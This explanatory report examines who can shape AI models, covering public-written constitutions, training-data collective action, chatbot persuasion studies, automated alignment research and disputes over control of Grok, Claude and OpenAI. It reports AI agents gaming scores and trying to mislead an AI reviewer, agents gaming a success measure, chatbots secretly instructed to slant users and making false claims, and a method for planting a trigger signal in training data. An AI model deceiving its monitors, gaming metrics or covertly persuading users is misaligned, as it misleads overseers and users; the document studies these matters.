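In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI model should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a research model on it. It also trained a second model on principles its own staff had written.

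The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and users found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype.

The exercise showed that a laboratory can train a model on principles written by people with no technical knowledge, with little loss of ability. The participants had no control over Claude, however. Anthropic decided whom to ask, which statements to remove before the vote and whether to use the result. It later chose to add one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3.

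### How large a group needs to be

People who contribute data can also try to change a model without the developer's permission. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how many of them this takes. In their main example, freelancers add an unusual character to their CVs so that a program sorting CVs by skill will link that character to the skill they choose. If the program learns as well as its data allow, the group's success rate is at least:

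1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ × Δ

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is how often the signal (the unusual character) already appears in everyone else's data. Δ measures how strongly other people's examples with the signal point to a different answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The formula compares the group's examples with the ordinary ones that contradict them, so the group needs fewer people when the signal is rarer.

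If the character appears in one ordinary CV in 10,000 and Δ is 1, a group supplying 0.1 per cent of the data is guaranteed to succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee falls to 50 per cent if the group supplies 0.02 per cent of the data, and disappears at 0.01 per cent. If the group instead picks a word that appears in a tenth of all CVs, it must supply half of the whole dataset for the same 90 per cent guarantee. Hardt's team trained a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform, and the results matched the theory well.

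A tiny group can therefore decide how a model responds to a signal that almost nobody else uses. This is little help to tenancy lawyers who want to change a chatbot's advice about deposits, because their examples would compete with all the other training data on the subject. Another limitation is that the formula describes programs that sort things into categories, and a chatbot's training is more complicated.

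Later work found that groups can reduce each other's success. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that succeeded almost every time on its own could fall to a success rate of nearly 25 per cent when a second group pursued its own aim. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem by giving bounds on success that a group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing. These groups also face free-riding (*Crowding Out The Noise*, 2025), much as the nine trainers did when they bargained together.

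### What one conversation does to an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* later published, is the largest study of whether chatbots change people's minds. The researchers paid 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

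The average set-up moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side. With the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

Chatbots persuaded best when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the extra claims were less reliable. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-up, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The errors don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are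 more compelling than truth". Telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more convincing.

In the same study, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than the researchers would expect from making a model a hundred times larger. Staff who direct post-training can therefore affect how persuasive a model is, even without meaning to. The researchers also made a small open model that could run on a laptop as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, by adding a second model to pick the most convincing of 12 possible replies. A political campaign could do the same, but it would lack a laboratory's audience of hundreds of millions, which is much harder to copy.

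*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's choices between candidates, on which they usually have firmer views. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans were assigned to chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points the other way. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

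These effects were larger than those usually found for video advertisements, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. According to Nature Asia (2025), the chatbots made such errors despite instructions to be truthful.

Participants in both studies talked to a chatbot designed to persuade them. A laboratory with a hidden agenda would more likely slant answers to ordinary requests. Fisher and colleagues tested something closer to that in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). About 300 Democrats and Republicans formed opinions on unfamiliar policies and divided a city's budget with help from a liberal, a conservative or a neutral chatbot. People given a liberal or conservative chatbot tended to move towards its side whichever party they supported,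 though those who knew more about AI seemed to move less. The experiment had only one session, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best test of a hidden slant in everyday use is an experiment from late 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever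 a conversation offered a natural opening. The researchers picked that subject because few people hold firm opinions on it and it can come up in conversations about work or money.

Even so, basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of these participants had seen the chatbot mention it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. By the end, 60 per cent had seen at least one mention.

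The hidden instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used the normal chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. In a hypothetical referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the single conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have changed it by 1 point, an estimate whose margin of error includes zero.

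The chatbot's limited openings to bring up basic income only partly explain the small effect. Even among people who heard its argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose habits gave it more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others, but their opinions shifted no further. A passing remark probably persuades much less than a conversation devoted to the subject. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open discussion.

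A determined company might shift opinions more than the study did, because it could train the model to persuade instead of relying on instructions, and could continue for years. But it would also face topics on which opinions are harder to change than basic income, and its users would have other sources of information. The study's participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, which may have made some of them wary.

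### From an effect to an election

An experiment measures what happens to people who have the conversation. To estimate the effect on an election, one also has to know how many voters would have it and how much of the change would last until they voted:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × effect on them × share of the effect that lasts

For the share of voters reached, Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports a survey of 5,273 American adults that the Pew Research Center carried out three weeks before the midterm elections. Eight per cent said they were using chatbots for information about them. For the effect, take 4 points, close to the largest American result from Lin's team, and treat each point on their scale as one voter in a hundred changing sides. If a third of that lasts, the result is:

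8% × 4 × ⅓ ≈ 0.11 percentage points

With 5 million votes cast, about 5,300 people would switch, which would matter only in an extremely close election.

Each number in the calculation is uncertain, and because they are multiplied together, doubling any one doubles the answer. The next table shows how the answer changes when one number is changed at a time, then when three are changed together.

| What changes | Voters reached | Effect, in points | Share that lasts | Change in vote share, in points |
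|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 4 | ⅓ | 0.11 |
| Only people who ask how to decide their vote | 3.2% | 4 | ⅓ | 0.04 |
| Everyone who ever asks a chatbot about politics | 44% | 4 | ⅓ | 0.59 |
| Voters as movable as on basic income | 8% | 21 | ⅓ | 0.56 |
| Conversations take place just before the vote | 8% | 4 | all | 0.32 |
| High reach, high effect and no fading | 44% | 21 | all | 9.24 |

The 3.2 per cent comes from the same Pew survey. The Korean blog Prism Agenda reports that 40 per cent of those seeking election information asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote. The 44 per cent comes from Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 Americans in which 56 per cent said they never use chatbots to learn about politics.

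Reach and effect matter most because their plausible values vary so widely. The last row is close to impossible, because it would require nearly half of all voters to have a full persuasive conversation just before polling day, with every chatbot pushing the same candidate, and to care as little about that choice as about basic income. The first row is also generous. It assumes that everyone looking for election information gets a persuasive conversation instead, and that an effect Lin's team measured only in people who preferred the other candidate applies to all of them.

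Usage records suggest low reach. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week of September 2026, in which about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3 per cent of political conversations ended in advice. It also found that political use rose by about 20 per cent in states holding primaries, so these figures may be higher in the last days before an election.

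The calculation for a hidden slant is slightly different because the field experiment's 1-point figure already includes users who never saw the argument. If 30 per cent of voters used the same slanted chatbot, the vote share would change by about 0.3 points. The margin of error runs from roughly half a point against the intended direction to 1.1 points in favour of it.

### Rivals and exposure

Even the larger figures in the table would not amount to power over an election, because each persuasive chatbot argued unopposed with people the researchers had paid to take part. In a real campaign, voters also hear from the other side, their families and the news.

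Rival models with opposite slants could greatly shrink the effect. If 60 per cent of the voters reached use a chatbot that favours one candidate and 40 per cent use an equally persuasive one that favours the other, the net effect is a fifth of what it would be if all the chatbots favoured the same candidate. The estimate in the first row of the table then falls from 0.11 points to about 0.02. But rivals may not be equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that Anthropic's tended to be the most persuasive. Rivals may also lean the same way. Graham and colleagues cite several studies in which language models usually leaned left.

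Exposure would probably hurt a company more than competition would. Users in the field experiment were slightly more likely to call the secretly instructed chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, even though its political remarks were restrained and occasional. When Grok brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations in May 2025, users noticed at once. A company that wants a larger effect has to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and both make discovery more likely.

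Outsiders can also look for a slant by regularly asking a model the same political questions and comparing the answers. This should work well if a company pushes all its users in one direction, but less well if the chatbot targets particular users based on stored information about them, because an auditor's new account might never receive the slanted answers. Users can't be relied on to report the slant either. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* cites evidence that people see a chatbot as more objective when its bias matches their own politics, so users it has persuaded are less likely to complain.

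## Tests of whether AI can replace the people who train and correct it

In the experiment by Graham and colleagues, AI wrote the slanted answers and scored most of the results. If laboratories could run all their training this way, data workers would lose what little bargaining power they have, and those directing the training would need far less help from other people. So far, AI does best at training work where someone has already decided how to measure success.

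### Training from written principles

In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, an influential early method for replacing human ratings with a model's own. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to break into her landlord's email account. The model drafts an answer, which may well contain instructions. The developer then gives it a written principle, such as that answers should not help with crimes, and the model criticises its draft against that principle and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.

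In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each question, and an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices train a reward model, as people's rankings would. The AI replaced people only in judging harm. People still wrote the principles, and Anthropic still used human ratings to teach the model to be helpful.

Gunjal and colleagues went further by having AI models write most of the marking criteria. But when a model misbehaved, researchers still had to think of a remedy, train the model with it and check that it worked.

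### Ten faults, with about 150 attempts at each

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of reducing ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could search the web, write code and start training runs on their own.

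For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper and submitted its code to an AI monitor, which rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent had about 30 minutes on one H200 chip to train the small model. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the agent read its own and the other agents' scores before trying again.

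Each fault had three to five tests that the agents tried to improve on. The score for one test was:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when a method closes some gaps more than others. Suppose a method raises one honesty test from 0.40 to 0.70 and another from 0.50 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. It closes 50 per cent of the first gap and 8 per cent of the second. The ordinary average is 29 per cent, but the geometric mean is √(0.50 × 0.08), or 20 per cent. If the second test had not improved, the overall score would have been zero. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

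The agents improved all ten scores. For every fault, their leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

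| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours per person |
| Attempts per fault | About 150 | About 4 |
| Could revise after seeing a score | Yes | No |
| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent, excluding chips | $150 per person |
| Share of the deception gap closed | 85% | 20% |

(The deception figures are from Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the experiment.)

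The comparison heavily favours the agents. If both groups' ideas were equally good and the scores differed only by luck, the best of 154 attempts would come from an agent 97 per cent of the time. So the result is weak evidence that an agent has better ideas than a researcher, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. It is much better evidence that agents cost less. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour cost about $130, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which an agent cost $22 an hour, including model training. Even at that rate, the five agents would cost about $700.

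Chen's team also ran a fairer test of whether the agents needed human guidance. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. But all the agents could read published research, and they saved researchers' time by using the expertise of the people who wrote it. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on an approach from a single 2023 paper. In a single trial, also on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent.

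In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full process. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because the unfinished model had already had some safety training and Sonnet 5 was working to raise the model's score on this kind of audit. Still, the result should worry suppliers of ordinary preference ratings.

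The researchers caught 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 attempts. Mostly, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer about what its method did. None of the 39 produced a winning method, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

The most important limitation is that people had already named, studied and written tests for all ten faults. If a new model misbehaves in a way that nobody has thought to measure, agents like these have no score to raise. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that in safety research generally, AI can take over problems that have a number to improve, but people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

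### Deciding which research is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this kind of decision. An AI model wrote research proposals on AI safety. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the raters felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the researchers in 60 per cent of the pairs. Other researchers would have agreed with them in an estimated 77 per cent.

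The team calculated the human figure by randomly drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who had not taken part in the original discussion, then checking whether the same proposal scored higher. A more common method uses only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals. It gives 83 per cent but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The models' results are hard to distinguish from guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that picks at random typically scores within about 5 points of 50 per cent. If a dozen models all guessed, the best would score about 58 or 59 per cent on average, so luck may explain much of Fable 5's 60 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

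The experts' choices are also an imperfect standard, because nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which would succeed. A commenter on the website LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and complained that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and could not search the web. Both the researchers and the model might have judged differently with more time and better tools.

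People may also find it hard to supervise research that AI does for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check. Even without any intent to deceive, AI agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and a laboratory would then believe it had made a model safe when it had not. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* gives a small example. In one of the three projects it describes at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, the supervising researcher failed to notice that the agents had gamed the measure of success.

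### What the layoffs of raters show

Two rounds of layoffs in 2025 looked like early signs of AI replacing its trainers. In August, more than 200 people who rated Google's AI products lost their jobs, most of them at the contractor GlobalLogic. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked why and was told only that the project was being ramped down (Goreja 2025, *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*).

Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train an automated rater. But Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* notes that outsiders did not know whether the system was good enough to replace them, and Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* cites a report that hiring of new raters continued. A company with a working replacement would have had little reason to hire more raters.

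There are at least two other explanations. Many of the workers believed they had lost their jobs for complaining about pay and conditions, and at least two filed complaints of retaliation with the US labour board. The company may also have wanted to cut costs. GlobalLogic paid its own expert raters $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontractors supplied people for the same work at $18 to $22. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports an allegation that the company was gradually replacing experienced raters with these cheaper ones. At the midpoints of the two ranges, that would cut the wage bill by a third without using AI. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for their own employees.

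xAI, now SpaceXAI, was more open about its reasons. In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 of the roughly 1,500 people who trained Grok. An internal email quoted in Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* said that the company no longer needed most of its generalists and would speed up its hiring of specialists. It planned to make the specialist team ten times as large. Staff had taken skills tests just before the cuts to determine their future roles, according to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs*. On xAI's own account, then, it wanted different people, and AI had not taken over the work.

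In June 2026 xAI paused hiring of specialists too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* relays the explanation that the company's recruiters could not keep up with applications. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that the team still had hundreds of experts that month.

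Mercor's growth suggests that spending on experts was rising quickly across the industry, which makes it unlikely that AI was replacing human trainers in general. But spending can rise even when the number of jobs falls. If a laboratory replaces 100 generalists at $20 an hour with 20 specialists at $120, its payroll rises from $2,000 to $2,400 an hour while it employs 80 fewer people. To tell whether AI is replacing trainers or laboratories are hiring a different kind of worker, researchers would need to know how many hours people spend on each task and whether a model now does the tasks they have stopped doing. Laboratories don't publish this information.

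### Who gains control when people are no longer needed

The tests suggest that laboratories can already automate much of the rating, and much of the search for remedies once somebody has defined a fault and written good tests for it. They still seem to need people to notice new kinds of fault, decide what counts as one and judge research that can't be checked quickly. They also need experts for knowledge that nobody has written down. In the bargaining example, nine united trainers got a tenth of the total value when the laboratory could produce 0.8 of it alone. Laboratories may already be past that level for routine ratings, but none of these experiments measured how close they are to it for the knowledge of a virologist or a tenancy lawyer.

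Raters would lose little control if AI replaced them, because they already follow someone else's guide. The few people who write the instructions, and the executives above them, would probably gain the most. A human rater can misread a new instruction, object to it or tell a journalist about it, whereas an AI grader can apply it to a million answers overnight, and nobody outside a small team may know that it has changed. In Chen's experiment, the agents worked from a briefing that defined the fault, named the tests and set the rules, so whoever writes such a briefing decides what the model will treat as misbehaviour.

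Research staff could lose more power than raters because they have more now. The staff's threat to quit, which helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, worked because the company could not run without them. If AI agents did most of the research, a board or chief executive could more easily ignore a similar threat. But executives' own control could become nominal if they had to rely on safety research that nobody at the company could check.

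Owners of compute gain when experiments become expensive. In Chen's main experiment, about 150 attempts of half an hour each took 75 chip-hours, which would cost $300 at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. But some faults may appear only when a large model works on its own for days. If each attempt used 1,000 chips for a week, 150 attempts would cost about $100 million at the same price, and only a handful of companies could afford to search for a remedy that way. A cloud company would earn more from renting out chips for such a search, but it would not decide what the laboratory searched for.

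Chen's team published its code and tests, so people outside the large laboratories could also use the method. For a few hundred dollars in chip time, plus the cost of running the agents, a university or a small company could try to repair a fault in a small open model without asking its developer. It could introduce a slant for the same cost. However, the agents in the experiment ran on Claude, so anyone using the same set-up would depend on Anthropic's terms and prices. They would also change only their own copy of the model, and people who use Claude or ChatGPT would still get whatever version the laboratory chose to release.

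## Case reports of disputes over who may change or direct a model

A laboratory chooses which version of its model the public gets, and others sometimes try to change that choice. An owner has overruled a chatbot's answers, a defence ministry has threatened to cut off a laboratory, employees have threatened to walk out, and a union has gone to court over its members' old emails. These disputes are direct tests of power, but several pressures usually acted at once, so it is hard to tell which one decided the result.

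### Grok and its owner

In 2025 Elon Musk complained that Grok repeated the views of the mainstream media and promised to correct it. No formal body at xAI could overrule him. Grok replies publicly on the social network X, so users could see the effects of a change within minutes.

The first big episode began at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody edited the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok started adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers about baseball and television. The remarks stopped the same day. Late on 15 May, xAI said that the edit was unauthorised, had bypassed the usual review and had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts, tightened its review of changes and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock. It never named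 the person responsible, so nobody outside xAI can say whether the edit reflected the owner's wishes, but for several hours one person with the right access changed what Grok told the public.

Musk openly supported the July changes. In June, Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail" and said he was working on it. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Under instructions published that weekend, Grok was to assume that subjective views in the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

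On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening xAI deleted posts, stopped Grok's written replies on X and removed the line about political incorrectness. Four days later it apologised and blamed a separate change, live for 16 hours, that made Grok match the tone of the posts it was answering. A Turkish court and a Polish minister took action against Grok only after xAI had begun removing the posts. Public outrage probably made the company move so fast.

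Musk changed Grok's politics despite the outrage. In September 2025, The New York Times published an analysis of how successive versions of Grok's instructions affected its answers to 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

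The newspaper also reported that on 10 July Musk apologised for an answer that named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and said he would fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead.

Musk had Grok changed quickly, and no resistance inside the company became public. But a third of the answers moved in the opposite direction from the one he wanted, so changing Grok was much easier than controlling how it changed. The Times tested changes to Grok's instructions, which are the easiest part to change. Retraining might have worked more consistently, as it did when Graham and colleagues trained a model on 200 slanted answers. The analysis also can't show whether Grok's answers changed any reader's mind.

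An owner may not need to give an order to influence a model's answers. Users noticed that Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the model's instructions within a week.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, disputed how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out facts the two sides mostly agreed on. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber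 operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with those limits in force, the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked for the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that existing surveillance law was written without AI in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very serious. The department held that it should decide how to conduct lawful operations, and that a supplier should have no veto.

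On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the limits. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what the country needs. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

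Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Claude can't be updated like ordinary software, so Anthropic could change the department's version only by training a replacement, which the department would test before use. Anthropic therefore controlled what the next Claude would learn, but the department controlled everything that happened on its own networks.

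Amodei refused on 26 February. Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for agencies such as the department to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, both work for the military. If they had taken the order literally, Anthropic might have been unable to train or run its models.

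The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower, excluding Anthropic from purchases for national security systems. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and said it had demanded a role in approving military decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had suggested the department could call it to ask for exceptions to the two limits. Anthropic had offered this as flexibility, but the department saw it as a veto. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

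### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. It won the one in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the statute gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors' other business with Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that she blocked the designation permanently but left the department free to choose a different supplier by lawful means.

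Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the department, arguing that the decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. He had supported the department in a submission in the other case, before the federal appeals court in Washington.

That court was more sympathetic to the government. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses. Lin, by contrast, thought officials wanted to make an example of a critic.

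On 25 September the appeals court ruled for the department by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it could refuse work that the department believed its contract allowed. The majority's reasoning therefore depended on Anthropic's control over how it trains its models. Lin had seen no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model, and the government had not explained why its own tests would miss such sabotage.

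On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November. The California case had also reached an appeals court in April (TechNet, *Trade Associations Amicus Brief*, 2026), before Lin's final ruling.

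Neither side has got what it originally wanted. The department, which asked for Claude without the limits, is now removing it from its systems, and Anthropic has lost the work it wanted to do with the limits in place. Both could do without the contract. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic. For Anthropic, the contract was worth at most $100 million a year, which is little compared with its spending on computing power. The larger threat to Anthropic came from the part of the government's action that affected its dealings with everyone else, which the California court ruled unlawful.

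The government may have less power over a developer when it wants a model it can't get elsewhere. In April, while the department was still removing Claude, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, and the White House was discussing collaboration with Anthropic. Two months later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, so being useful to the government gave the company only limited protection.

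Amodei had argued his case in essays and interviews, which had angered officials, so the dispute doesn't show how the government would treat a laboratory that refused quietly. Congress could also change the consequences of refusing. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill included a ban on designating domestic companies for declining contract terms.

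### OpenAI's staff and the board

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority over their chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no vote on the board, and neither did the staff.

By the following week, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Microsoft had offered to hire all the signers, which made the threat easier to carry out. If they had left, the directors would have kept full control of the company but had almost no staff to run it.

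By the end of 21 November, Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors left the board. The staff did not win everything, since the fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation and did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

The staff had enough power to reverse a decision that the board was entitled to make, but they were pushing in the same direction as Altman, the investors and Microsoft. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale, valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, that would have let employees sell some of their holdings. Testing what staff could achieve alone would require a case in which nearly all of them opposed the chief executive and no wealthy company had offered them jobs, and no leading laboratory has had such a dispute in public. The crisis was also about who should run OpenAI, so it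 is only indirect evidence that staff could make executives change a model.

### Letters, resignations and unions

Employees have since won narrower disputes, usually when the company had little to lose by conceding or outsiders were pressing for the same thing. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign. The terms were difficult to defend, and OpenAI had little to lose by dropping them. Altman said he was embarrassed, and within about a week the company was releasing former employees from the promise.

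Attempts to change how laboratories handle safety have achieved less. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned that same month, saying that the company had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI broke up his team. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking laboratories to protect staff who warn about risks. Neither protest led to any publicly known change in how OpenAI trained or released a model.

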